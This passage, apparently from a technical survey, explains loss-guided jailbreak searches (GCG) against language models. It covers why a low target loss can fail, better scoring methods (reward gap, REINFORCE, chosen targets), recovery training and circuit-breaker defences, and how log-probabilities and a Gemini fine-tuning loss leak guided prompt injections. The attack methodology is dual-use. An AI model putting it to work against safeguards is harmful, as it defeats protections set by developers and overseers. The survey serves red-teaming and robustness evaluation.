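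Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates. The probabilities of the first few tokens changed most. In a second experiment, they compared ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples with fine-tuning under a penalty that strongly discouraged changes to the probabilities of the first five tokens and weakly discouraged changes to later ones. The rate of harmful answers was 88.9% with ordinary fine-tuning and 4.6% with the penalty. Keeping the probabilities of the first few tokens near their original values was enough to preserve most of the refusals.

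To address the weakness at the opening, Qi and colleagues taught the model to recover. They wrote 256 training examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained the model to give the refusal right after the request. The other half, they trained it to give the refusal after the request and between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer. In the detective example, a developer would train the model to continue "The gardener" with "I'm sorry, I can't give away the ending." Qi and colleagues also included harmless requests paired with the model's original answers, so that it would stay useful.

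| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Supplying 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, on the same 330 instructions | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, on requests from Zou and colleagues' collection | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varying the sampling settings, on the 330 instructions | 54.9% | 11.3% |

Retraining made the model slightly less useful. In a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model, the original model's answers won 51.8% of the time and the retrained model's won 49.5%.

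The remedy nearly eliminated the attacks that supply an opening, which closely resemble the new training examples. GCG kept about half of its success on the 330 instructions and somewhat less than a third on the other collection. If GCG only produced an opening, and the model now reliably recovered from harmful openings, GCG's success should have fallen about as far as that of the attacks that supply one. Its remaining success suggests that a suffix also affects what the model writes after the opening.

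GCG does much worse against at least one newer small model, Qwen3-4B, released in 2025. In tests by Ciosek and colleagues, it succeeded on 5.0% of one set of requests and on none of a second set. The search may have failed to lower the loss, or it may have lowered the loss and the model still refused. The success rate alone doesn't show which happened, and the two failures call for different defences and different attacks.

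### What the suffixes do inside the model

Researchers have since looked inside models to find out why GCG's strings have this effect. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) used GCG to find 1,200 suffixes against Gemma2-2B, each for a single request, and tried them on 741 harmful requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%.

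Ben-Tov and colleagues traced the suffix's effect to a few tokens that the user never types. Chat software inserts fixed markers between the user's message and the model's answer, and the model processes these markers just before it writes its first word. Attention is the mechanism that moves information between positions in a text. When the researchers blocked attention from the suffix to the markers, nearly all of 1,000 successful jailbreaks failed. When they copied the attention results at the markers from a successful attack into a failed attack on the same request, most of the failed attacks succeeded.

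In some tests, Ben-Tov and colleagues started the model's answer with a compliant phrase themselves, so the suffix no longer had to produce one. Many suffixes still succeeded more often than a meaningless string of punctuation, and blocking attention from the suffix to the markers still defeated most of these attacks. So the suffix changes P(rest, given the opening) as well as P(opening), even though the search measured only the loss on the opening. The low loss resulted partly from a broader change in how the model processed the request.

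That change is visible at the last marker, where the suffix dominated in successful attacks and the harmful request contributed very little. GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as other kinds of added text, including a hand-written instruction to comply. The more a suffix dominated, the more requests it tended to work on, with a moderate correlation of 0.55. When Ben-Tov and colleagues weakened the strongest 1% of the connections from the user's text to the markers, the success rate on a set of GCG prompts fell from 60% to between 9% and 24%, depending on the model. Scores on ordinary tasks fell by at most about two percentage points.

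Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, used the refusal direction to study the same kind of suffix. This direction is the average of a model's internal activations over harmful prompts minus the average over harmless ones. Earlier work had shown that adding it to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and that removing it makes the model refuse harmful ones less often. Ball and colleagues generated 10,000 GCG suffixes for each of four open models and tried each suffix on requests other than the one it was made for.

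In three of the models, the best predictor of a suffix's success was how far it pushed the activations away from the refusal direction. In Vicuna-13B, the request's own position along that direction was a better predictor. Similarity in meaning between the request a suffix was optimized for and the new request predicted little. Some suffixes failed on the request they were optimized for but worked on others, which suggests that they do more than lower the loss on one target.

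These are correlations, but Ball and colleagues also tried an intervention. They changed GCG's score to reward a push away from refusal as well as a low loss on the target. Against Llama-3.2-1B, the success rate across requests rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting, and it fell below the original rate when they gave the new term too much weight. The increase fits their account, but its small size suggests that the ordinary target loss already captures much of what the new term could add, or that the refusal direction is only part of the explanation. Their measurements also explained far less of the variation in success for this model than for the other three.

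The attention account is also incomplete. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, ran GCG with the adjustable tokens placed before the request instead of after it. This raised the success rate from 45% to 60% against Qwen2.5-7B but lowered it from 94% to 71% against Mistral-7B. When attacks with tokens at the front succeeded, most layers of the model paid more attention to the harmful request than to the added tokens, the reverse of what one would expect if jailbreaks worked by drawing attention away from the request. This doesn't directly conflict with the findings of Ben-Tov and colleagues, who measured contributions at the markers before the answer, whereas Eddoubi and colleagues measured attention from the words of the answer. Eddoubi and colleagues suggest also looking at refusal directions, which might explain both placements, but Ball and colleagues measured only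 suffixes.

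## Why a low loss is not the same as a successful jailbreak

A loss-guided search tries to make one opening likely, but the attacker wants a complete and harmful answer, and either can happen without the other. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, compare the two by adding up probabilities. The probability of an opening is the total for every answer that starts with it, including answers that go on to refuse, change the subject or stop. The probability of a successful attack is the total for every answer that satisfies the request, whatever its first words. Nobody can compute that second total, because there are far too many such answers, so the search uses the first as a stand-in. The two are related by

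P(success) = P(opening) × P(success, given the opening) + P(other openings) × P(success, given another opening)

The loss on the opening measures only the first factor. Suppose a user in the quiz example takes "Answer:" as the target and tries two more prompts.

| | Prompt C | Prompt D |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of opening with "Answer:" | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Loss on "Answer:" | 0.51 | 2.30 |
| Chance of revealing the capital after "Answer:" | 0.05 | 0.7 |
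| Chance of revealing it after any other opening | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| Overall chance of revealing it | 0.04 | 0.43 |

After prompt C, the assistant usually writes something like "Answer: wouldn't you like to know!" After prompt D, it often writes "It's Canberra, but don't tell the others." A loss-guided search would choose prompt C, although prompt D works about eleven times as often.

### A low total can hide an unlikely first word

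A model may fail to produce the exact target text even when the loss on that text is low. In *AmpleGCG*, Liao and Sun (2024) examined suffixes that reached a low loss against Llama-2-7B-Chat and still failed. The loss on the first token was much higher than on the later ones, so the model tended to begin with a word such as "Sorry" and then refuse. The low losses on the later tokens did not help the attacker, because each was computed as if the model had already written the target tokens before it.

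Take the four-token target "The answer is Canberra" and two prompts that give it almost the same probability.

| Token | Probability after prompt E | Probability after prompt F |
|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| "answer" | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| "is" | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| "Canberra" | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| Whole text | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Total loss | 4.07 | 4.09 |

Prompt E has the slightly lower loss, but the assistant starts with "The" only 2% of the time, and its other answers are probably refusals. After prompt F, it starts with "The" 36% of the time and may then depart from the target wording by writing "The capital is Canberra", which gives the user the same information. If only the exact wording counted, as in an injection test with a fixed phrase, the two prompts would be equally good.

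*Don't Say No* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem by giving the early tokens more weight in the loss. With illustrative weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the weighted loss is 1.60 for prompt E and 1.02 for prompt F, so the search would select prompt F.

An unlikely first token can't explain every failure. If the total loss on a target is 0.3, the whole text has a probability of 0.74, so the first token must be at least that likely. An average loss of 0.3 doesn't guarantee this, because a long target can have a low average and still begin with a very unlikely token, as in the earlier 20-token example. A reported loss of 0.3 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is the total or the average.

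### Compliant openings with nothing behind them

Attacks also fail after the model has written the target opening. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) shows a GCG attack in which Google's Gemma 1.1 7B gave the target opening a probability of over 60% but then completed the answer harmlessly. In the answers that Zhou and colleagues collected, the model sometimes apologises straight after the compliant opening, sometimes repeats the opening over and over, and sometimes offers further help without having given any.

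To measure how common such failures are, Zhu and colleagues ran 800 GCG attacks with the usual "Sure, here is" target, covering 50 harmful requests and four open models, and labelled every answer by hand. About 90% of the attacks failed on each model, but in different ways. The next table gives the breakdown from their main experiment, in which a language model judged the answers. "Incomplete" answers stop after the opening or soon after. "Unfaithful" ones go off topic, are vague or treat the request as a joke.

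| Model | Success | Refusal | Incomplete | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 13.0% | 72.3% | 0.0% | 14.6% |
| Llama-3 8B | 12.8% | 45.6% | 22.1% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 16.8% | 48.3% | 16.8% | 18.1% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 11.2% | 4.0% | 17.0% | 67.8% |

Gemma-2 gave harmful answers about as rarely as the other three models, but judging the models only by refusal phrases would make it seem by far the weakest of the four.

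In the hand-labelled answers, a lower final loss went with fewer refusals but more incomplete and unfaithful responses, and the overall failure rate stayed above 80%. Zhu and colleagues then skipped the search. They wrote the opening into the model's answer themselves, which is equivalent to a loss of zero, and let the model continue. The refusals disappeared, but the success rate was not much higher than under GCG. Qi and colleagues had more success with supplied openings, probably because they took theirs from real harmful answers, which give the model much more to continue than a stock phrase followed by a restatement of the request.

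A stronger search should help if the attack fails because the loss is too high, but do little if the problem is the target output. Doubling the suffix from 20 to 40 tokens generally lowered the final loss. On Llama-2, where most failures were refusals, it also raised the success rate from 13.0% to 26.1%. On the three newer models, the success rate barely changed, and on Gemma-2 it fell slightly, to 9.5%. When the search could rewrite the whole prompt, Gemma-2 refused only 0.7% of the time, but the attack still succeeded in only 7.4% of cases.

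Zhu and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained newer models to recover from the opening "Sure, here is". They have no direct evidence, but it would fit the pattern, and that opening has been the standard target since 2023.

### Harmful answers in other words

A search guided by loss can also miss a prompt that works. Llama-3 tends to begin its answers with "Here" and rarely with "Sure", so a search for "Sure, here is" works partly to produce an unnatural first word. When Zhu and colleagues removed "Sure" from the target, GCG consistently reached lower losses and succeeded more often.

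Geisler and colleagues traced one attack on Llama 3 8B that was guided by a different score, described below. At step 7, a randomly sampled answer was harmful, and by step 17 the answer from greedy decoding was too. The loss on the usual compliant opening fell during the first steps and then rose again, because the model was now complying in different words. An attack guided by that loss would have scored the later steps as worse. They also saw models refuse in their first sentences and then answer, which a score based on a compliant opening cannot detect.

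Liao and Sun likewise found many working suffixes with fairly high losses at every stage of a search. A follow-up paper, *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024), summarizes their result by calling a low loss neither sufficient nor necessary for a jailbreak.

### How well the loss predicts success

The loss still helps predict whether a prompt will work. Xie and colleagues tested how well it separated working prompts from failures, using suffixes that two attack methods had produced against Vicuna-13B. Prompts with a high loss generally failed, but those with a loss below 0.3 included many successes and many failures. The loss had an AUROC of 0.82, which means a randomly chosen working prompt had a lower loss than a randomly chosen failure 82% of the time. (Guessing would give 50%.) That is enough to steer a search away from prompts that are unlikely to work, but the loss is a poor basis for choosing a single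 best prompt.

GCG chooses the suffix with the lowest loss. Liao and Sun found that on 30 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, this suffix succeeded 20% of the time. When they tried every candidate the search had tested, at least one worked for 77% of the requests. This comparison heavily favors the second method, because the search tested 256 candidates at each of 1,000 steps, and judge errors accumulate over so many attempts. Still, for requests that the attack could break at all, about 12,300 candidates worked on average, or roughly one in twenty. Liao and Sun also report that suffixes with lower losses were more likely to work.

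Zhou and colleagues ran a smaller test of the same question. Over 500 steps of GCG, they sampled 50 suffixes every 25 steps and measured how often each one succeeded. The most successful suffix did not have the lowest loss, either across the whole run or among the last 50. Two judges agreed on the result for the last 50. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because when 50 suffixes have similar scores, the best by one measure will often differ from the best by another, even if the two measures correlate well overall.

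An attacker who wants one suffix to work on many requests must also combine their losses, usually by averaging them. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breadth Beats Depth* that this average is unreliable. A request that the suffix already breaks still has a loss above zero, so the search can keep lowering the average by reducing the loss on easy requests, without breaking the hard ones.

| | Losses on the four targets | Average loss | Targets that greedy decoding writes |
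|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix G | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 2.0 | 0.54 | 3 for certain |
| Suffix H | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | All 4 |

A total loss of 0.6 on a target means the model gives the whole target a probability of 0.55. Each token must then have a probability of at least 0.55, more than all the alternatives combined, so greedy decoding will produce the target. Suffix G has the lower average loss, but its fourth target has a probability of only 0.14 and may never appear.

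Xiao and colleagues add two measures to the average loss: the loss on the hardest requests and the share of requests below a loss threshold. They also replace GCG's single long search with several short ones and continue only the most promising. These changes raised GCG's success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 43.7% to 78.7%. In a comparison that nearly isolates the effect of the average, they kept the new search and measures but picked the final suffix by average loss, and the rate was 55.0%. The other 24 points or so came from choosing differently among finished suffixes. The added measures are also computed from the losses on the targets, so the result is evidence against averaging but doesn't show that the losses are useless.

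### Subtracting the loss on a refusal

Researchers have proposed three main replacements for the loss on a fixed opening. One compares the compliant answer with a refusal. Xie and colleagues use their measure, described earlier, of how strongly training encouraged an answer relative to a reference model. Their score, the reward gap, is this measure for a harmless answer minus the same measure for the harmful target:

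gap = ln(trained ÷ reference, for the harmless answer) − ln(trained ÷ reference, for the target)

A lower gap is better for the attacker, and below zero the model favours the harmful target more than its training should allow. Suppose a reference model gives the refusal "Sorry, no spoilers!" a probability of 0.01 and the target "Answer: Canberra" a probability of 0.2 after either of two prompts. The trained quiz assistant gives the target 0.1 after both prompts, so the loss is the same for both. If it gives the refusal 0.4 after the first prompt and 0.02 after the second, the gaps are 4.38 and 1.39, and the search will select the second prompt.

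On the Vicuna-13B prompts, the gap had an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.82 for the loss. Part of that advantage probably comes from the judge, which looked for refusal phrases. The gap includes the probability of a refusal, which makes it easier to predict whether one will appear. The test gives little evidence about whether the answers were useful.

The method needs a suitable reference model. When Xie and colleagues left it out, the search only raised the probability of the target and lowered that of the harmless answer. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the share of requests for which at least one of ten attempts worked dropped from 10.6% to zero. They attribute this to the search putting too much effort into suppressing the harmless answer. Cutting the probability of one particular refusal from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰ improves such a score by 11.5, but no one reading the model's answers would notice the difference.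 Using a much smaller reference model, TinyLlama, brought the success rate back to 10.6%, though the rate with only one attempt per request was still zero.

Zhou and colleagues avoid the need for a reference model by penalising a list of common refusal phrases. Once a phrase is very unlikely, their formula stops rewarding the search for making it less likely still. Because the penalty covers only listed phrases, it has little effect when a model withholds the dangerous part of an answer without using a refusal phrase, as OpenAI's safe-completion training encourages.

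### Choosing targets that suit the model

Another approach still uses the loss on an opening but chooses the opening more carefully. Zhu and colleagues look for an opening that the model is fairly likely to produce and that leads to a complete answer. Models without refusal training write the candidates, with some guidance from the model under attack. They then compute each candidate's loss on the model under attack, let that model continue from it several times, and have a judge score the continuations. The search targets the best candidate or any of several.

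With a single chosen target, GCG's success rate rose from 12.8% to 54.6% on Llama-3 and from 11.2% to 42.0% on Gemma-2. Longer suffixes now also helped, raising the rate on Gemma-2 to 51.0%. The gain was smaller on Llama-2, from 13.0% to 24.0%, and most of the remaining failures there were refusals. The same judge chose the targets and scored the attacks, but Zhu and colleagues report similar relative gains with three other judges. They also say that none of the answers contained materially harmful information beyond what anyone could find on the internet.

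This method takes more preparation for each request and each model, and the targets stay fixed once the search begins. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead takes targets from the model under attack. It samples the model's answers to the current prompt, chooses one that is harmful and relevant, searches for a while with that answer as the target, and then samples again. Each target is something the model already has a reasonable chance of writing, but the first one can be hard to find. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 samples, finding a suitable target would take thousands of samples.

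Xiu and colleagues report 100% success on 40 open models, compared with an average of 53.2% for the strongest older methods on four of those models. The 100% result needs independent confirmation, because the attack selects its targets with a scorer very similar to the one used to judge its success.

### Scoring the whole answer

The most direct remedy is to score what the attacker wants. Geisler and colleagues define the goal as the average harmfulness of the model's answers, weighted by each answer's probability. If a judge's score for each answer equals the true probability that the answer is harmful, this average is the probability that the model gives a harmful answer.

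To search for prompts that raise this average, the attack uses REINFORCE, a standard technique from reinforcement learning. It samples a few answers and gives each one a weight, which is its score minus the average score of the others. If three answers score 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, the first gets a weight of 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75, and the others get −0.45 and −0.30. The search then lowers the loss on the first answer and raises it on the other two, in proportion to the weights. The attack is still guided by losses, but it keeps changing the texts whose losses it measures.

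At the start, the model refuses everything, so all the scores are near zero and comparing them gives the search no direction. Geisler and colleagues therefore keep the usual compliant opening among the answers as a starting point. Adding one random sample alongside it didn't help. Success on Llama 3 8B rose from around 35% to 56% when the search also kept the most likely harmful answer so far, and to 73% when it included the current greedy answer too.

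Most of the new score's benefit seems to come from using it when GCG tests candidates and picks one. With the new score at that step, even random swaps beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin, and a gradient computed from the old target worked well. Ciosek and colleagues likewise found that a rough gradient is good enough when the final choice is made with a good test.

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, don't use the loss. Their search changes words in the request and scores the model's full answer with a small model that they trained to rate harmfulness. In one experiment on 100 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, they kept the search the same and changed only the score. The success rate was 1% with random scores, 8% when the score was the likelihood of "Sure, here is", and 59% when it was the harmfulness of the answer. The last two searches took almost the same time per request. This is an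 unusually clean comparison of two scores within one search, but the 8% isn't a fair estimate of what GCG can do, since this search adds no suffix and the target didn't restate the request.

The table collects the main comparisons. The requests, judges and searches differ between studies, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Study | Model | Success with the likelihood of a standard opening | Success with the new score or target |
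|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Llama-3 8B | 12.8% | 54.6% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Gemma-2 9B | 11.2% | 42.0% |
| Geisler and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% |
| Geisler and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% |
| Wu and colleagues | Llama-2 7B | 8% | 59% |

An attack that scores whole answers has to generate them, which takes far longer than scoring a short target in one run of the model. Wu and colleagues' method used an average of 877 answers per request. Such an attack also depends on its judge, because the search can exploit the judge's mistakes. Geisler and colleagues used the same judge to guide the attack and to measure success, so their gains may be somewhat inflated. Wu and colleagues used separate judges for these two tasks, and had two people rate 200 answers without seeing any scores. One person counted 70.5% of the answers as successful attacks and the other 72.5%,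 compared with 71.0% for the automated judge.

### What a failed attack proves

These results matter for anyone who uses GCG to test whether a model or a defence is safe. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that an attack's loss should be consistent, meaning that a better value always corresponds to a stronger attack. The loss on a fixed opening is not consistent in this sense. Even a perfect search could end with a very low loss and a harmless answer, and the evaluator would then record the model as robust.

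Geisler and colleagues attacked a version of Llama 3 8B protected by circuit breakers, a defence that retrains a model so that its internal processing breaks down when it begins to produce harmful text. GCG succeeded on 2% of requests with the usual target and on 14% with targets chosen by Zhu and colleagues' method. Scoring whole answers raised the success rate to 23%, and to 50% when the search started from harmful answers that the unprotected model had given. The 50% figure covers only requests on which an attack had already succeeded against the unprotected model, and the protected model often began to stutter late in its answers. Still, an evaluator who had run only the first test would have concluded that the defence stopped the attack on nearly every request.

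A success rate is easier to interpret if the evaluator also reports the loss on each token of the target and reads a sample of the answers.

| What the evaluator finds | Likely explanation | Useful next test |
|---|---|---|
| The loss stays high | The search is too weak, or the target is unnatural for this model | A longer search, and openings the model often uses |
| The loss is low, but the target doesn't appear | One or two tokens, often the first, account for most of the loss | More weight on the early tokens |
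| The target appears, but the answer is harmless | The model recovers, or the opening doesn't lead to a real answer | A score for the whole answer |

GCG's low success against Qwen3-4B, mentioned earlier, could belong in any of these rows, so it is weak evidence that the model is robust.

A failed attack is better evidence when the search scored the whole answer, but only if the attacker ran that search against the model in question. Wu and colleagues report a success rate of only 10% against GPT-5.4, using the best of 25 prompts for each request. But they found those prompts by attacking open models, not GPT-5.4, so the 10% measures how well the prompts transfer rather than what a direct search would achieve.

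## Who can see the loss

Most of the attacks described so far ran on open models, whose weights anyone can download. The companies behind GPT, Claude and Gemini keep the weights on their own servers and decide what to return with each answer. Someone who receives only the text can't compute the loss on a target. A company can therefore try to stop loss-guided searches by withholding the loss, and several have moved in that direction. But the loss has leaked through at least one service whose designers didn't intend to reveal it, and an attacker can also search on an open model and hope that the resulting prompt works on a closed one.

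### What each kind of access reveals

| Access | What the attacker gets | What remains of the search signal |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The weights, and so every probability and gradient | The exact loss on any target, and a gradient for choosing which edits to test |
| Grey-box | Text, with some probabilities or losses | A partial or noisy loss, which can rank edits but gives no shortlist of them |
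| Black-box | Text alone | Whatever a judge can tell from the answers |

White-box access also gives the attacker privacy. GCG's 256,000 loss evaluations all run on the attacker's own computer, so nobody else learns of the attack until the attacker uses the finished prompt. With the other two kinds of access, every measurement is a request that the company can log, charge for or refuse.

Grey-box access varies a lot. A service that returns log-probabilities usually gives them for the tokens the model generated and for a short list of the most likely alternatives at each position. Labunets and colleagues note that OpenAI listed the top 20 tokens, while smaller providers such as Cohere and GooseAI gave log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

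A list of the 20 most likely tokens can hide early progress in a search. Suppose the quiz assistant opens with "Sorry" 95% of the time. The other 19 tokens share at most 5%, so any token with a probability above 0.25% must appear on the list. If "Answer" has a probability of 1%, the attacker can read its log-probability. If its probability is one in a million, it will probably be missing from the list, and the attacker may see no change even when an edit makes it a hundred times as likely.

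The list also lacks the probabilities an attacker needs for later tokens in the target. Once the assistant has written "Sorry", the next probabilities are for the token after "Sorry", not the token that would follow "Answer". An attacker therefore can't add up the loss on the whole target unless the service lets users supply the beginning of the answer. The first token often accounts for most of the loss, which makes this less of an obstacle. But a search that uses only the first token's loss can easily end with a prompt that changes the subject, as Zou and colleagues feared when they decided against "Sure" as a target.

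### Why companies return log-probabilities, and why some have stopped

Developers have legitimate uses for log-probabilities. For example, a program might sort customers' emails by asking a model for a one-word label. If the model gives "refund" a probability of 0.98, the program can act on the label, and if the probability is 0.52, it can pass the email to a person. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) presented log-probabilities on Vertex AI, Google's platform for businesses, as a way for developers to see why Gemini chose one word over another and to build more reliable applications.

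The same numbers help attackers. Labunets and colleagues describe earlier attacks that could reveal the log-probability of a token the attacker picked. These attacks combined log-probabilities with a setting that lets customers make chosen tokens more likely. Other researchers used the outputs of closed models to work out technical secrets, such as the size of a model's internal layers. Labunets and colleagues report that companies responded by returning fewer log-probabilities or none.

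Google has changed its policy on log-probabilities several times. One developer, in the forum thread *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, describes almost a year in which access came and went. Another reported in *Get logprobs at output token level* that a daily limit stopped them after three requests. In 2026, J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether their absence was a mistake. A reply on the forum, which Google runs, said without giving a reason that the models were working as intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". It is less clear whether older models still return them. J_Kvt could still get log-probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a developer in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* had lost them for version 2.5 as well.

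At OpenAI, access to log-probabilities depends on whether the model reasons before it answers, writing out working that the user usually doesn't see. As of October 2026, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers not to request log-probabilities when reasoning is on. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so they don't return them. Developers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and the instructions imply that log-probabilities are then available. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers reported that GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 returned log-probabilities in tests, though requests for more than one alternative per token often failed with a server error.

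OpenAI doesn't explain the link with reasoning, and it may have nothing to do with security. Reasoning would make the numbers harder to use in any case, because the probability of an answer then depends on the working that comes before it:

P(answer) = sum over all possible workings of P(working) × P(answer, given that working)

Suppose the quiz assistant decides in its working to refuse 99% of the time, and otherwise writes "Answer: Canberra" with probability 0.9. The overall probability of the target is then about 0.009. An attacker who saw log-probabilities only for the answer would find that the target had a probability near zero in 99 answers out of 100 and 0.9 in the other. An edit that doubled the chance of the assistant deciding to answer would change neither probability.

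Anthropic lets developers use Claude through software written for OpenAI's models. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, as of November 2026 this route ignores requests for log-probabilities and always returns an empty field for them. The page directs developers to Anthropic's own interface for several other missing features, but not for log-probabilities.

None of the three companies documents a way to get log-probabilities from its most capable current model, and they mostly don't say why. The lack of access also hurts people who have nothing to do with attacks. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer who could no longer get log-probabilities from GPT-5 asked how else to score the model's confidence.

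### The Gemini fine-tuning leak

A company that withholds log-probabilities can still reveal the loss through a fine-tuning service, which lets customers train the company's model on their own examples without seeing the weights. The service reports the training loss so that customers can tell whether the training is working. Customers write both the prompts and the outputs in these examples, so if the training hardly changes the model, the reported loss indicates how likely the original model was to produce an output the customer chose.

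Labunets and colleagues used this to guide prompt injections against two of Google's Gemini models. The reported number was the loss on the target plus an unknown amount that depended on the prompt. With long outputs, the extra amount made almost no difference. With short ones, such as the name of a dog breed, the prompt that ranked best of ten by reported loss was usually among the best few by true log-probability. Like the rough gradients discussed earlier, the reported loss often didn't rank the best edit first, but it was still much better than chance.

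The test used 40 hand-written injections from PurpleLlama, a collection published by Meta. The search surrounded each injection with tokens that it could change and left the instruction itself alone. An attack counted as a success only if the model obeyed the instruction without telling the user about it. (Gemini sometimes gave the game away by explaining that a comment in the text had told it what to say.)

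| Attack | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| The injection as written | 27.5% | 42.5% |
| The same search, with random numbers in place of the loss | 43.8% | 61.3% |
| The search guided by the reported loss | 65.3% | 82.0% |

Comparing the last row with the first overstates the effect of the loss, because the search with random numbers also did much better than the original injections. Both searches ran for 45 rounds, used a language model to judge the answers after each round, and kept the string with the highest success rate. So even the search without a loss got some guidance from the text of the answers. Keeping the best of 45 noisy scores also inflates both results. On each model, the search with the loss scored about 21 percentage points higher than the search with random numbers, which is slightly more than half of the total gain.

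When the injection tried to send the user to a fake password page, the attack worked only about 10% of the time on 1.5 Flash and 20% on 1.0 Pro. It was also slow, taking about 15 hours per injection against 1.0 Pro and 60 hours against 1.5 Flash, compared with 15 minutes for the search with random numbers. The fine-tuning was free at the time, and the whole project cost less than $10 in other fees.

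Labunets and colleagues told Google about the leak on 18 November 2024, and Google limited the relevant settings in early April 2025. Google blocked training so slight that it barely changes the model, and made the service process examples in groups of at least four so customers couldn't match a loss to a single input. Labunets and colleagues describe no attack on the repaired service, so the evidence that the repair works is Google's own account.

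The question soon mattered much less in practice. According to Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*, the API has had no model to fine-tune since Google retired Gemini 1.5 Flash-001 in May 2025, about a month after the repair. Vertex AI still offered fine-tuning. OpenAI had tightened a similar setting in its service around January 2025, while Labunets and colleagues were testing it. They had reported nothing to OpenAI and don't know why it made the change. They argue that the idea could apply to other companies' services, but they demonstrated it only on Gemini.

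### What the limits cost honest developers

Labunets and colleagues doubt that limiting training settings can be a general solution. Developers need different settings for datasets of different sizes, and gentle training is often more stable, so a company that forbids it will make some legitimate projects harder.

How much such a limit hurts honest developers depends on where the company sets it. The attack needed training so gentle that the model barely changed, which defeats the purpose of fine-tuning. A limit that excluded only such training should hardly affect honest developers. Google's new minimum was far higher than that, presumably to leave a margin of safety, and a developer with an unusual dataset might run into it. Labunets and colleagues don't report how many customers the change affected or how much worse those customers' models became.

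The alternatives have drawbacks too. A company could stop reporting the training loss, but customers would then have to finish and test a model to learn that the training had gone wrong. It could report losses in a random order, but Labunets and colleagues show that an attacker could still recover useful values. It could also scan the training examples for harmful content, as some companies already do. But attackers can disguise the content, and an injection may contain nothing obviously harmful, such as "State that the output is 10", which is an attack only because of where it appears.

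### Attacks found on open models

When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can compute the model's loss. An attacker can run the search on such a model and then send the resulting prompt to a closed one. This works only if the prompt transfers, which is plausible because developers train their models on similar text and teach them to refuse in similar ways.

Transfer was one of the main claims of Zou and colleagues' 2023 paper. They summed the loss over several requests and several open models so that the result would depend less on the peculiarities of any one model. Counting a request as broken if any of several suffixes worked, they succeeded on about 87% of requests to GPT-3.5, 47% to GPT-4 and 2% to Claude 2. They suggested that the GPT results might be so high because one of the open models, Vicuna, was trained on conversations with ChatGPT. If so, the 87% is better evidence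 of transfer between related models than of transfer to closed models in general.

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), Meade, Patel and Reddy challenged the broader claim. Across 13 models, they found that suffixes from one open model transferred poorly and inconsistently to others. Models trained on comparisons between better and worse answers were very hard to break even when the search ran directly on them. A suffix may therefore fail on such a model because the model is robust, not because suffixes don't transfer.

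Ball and colleagues' work on the refusal direction may explain the unevenness. If a suffix works by pushing a model's activations away from refusal, it should transfer when it happens to push the second model's activations the same way. The search does not select for this, since it uses only the loss on the first model.

The Gemini experiments also tested transfer, but only between models from one company. The next table compares strings found by the loss-guided search with strings found by the search that used random numbers.

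| Model searched | Model attacked | Injection as written | Random numbers | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 Pro | 1.0 Pro, under another version name | 41.0% | 64.5% | 87.5% |
| 1.0 Pro | 1.5 Flash | 29.5% | 45.0% | 56.0% |
| 1.0 Pro | 2.0 Flash | 45.5% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| 1.5 Flash | 1.0 Pro | 39.5% | 71.5% | 72.0% |
| 1.5 Flash | 1.5 Pro | 31.5% | 55.5% | 60.5% |
| 1.5 Flash | 2.0 Flash | 48.0% | 85.5% | 89.0% |

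The last column supports Labunets and colleagues' conclusion that their attacks transfer well, but in four of the six rows, the strings from the random search did almost as well. The attacks' advantage over random search shrinks from 23 points in the first row to 11 on 1.5 Flash and to between 0.5 and 5 in the other rows. The benefit of using the loss seems to have been largely specific to the model that supplied it. The high rates on 2.0 Flash probably reflect that model's weakness to altered injections of any kind. Labunets and colleagues suggest that it may be better at following instructions, including injected ones.

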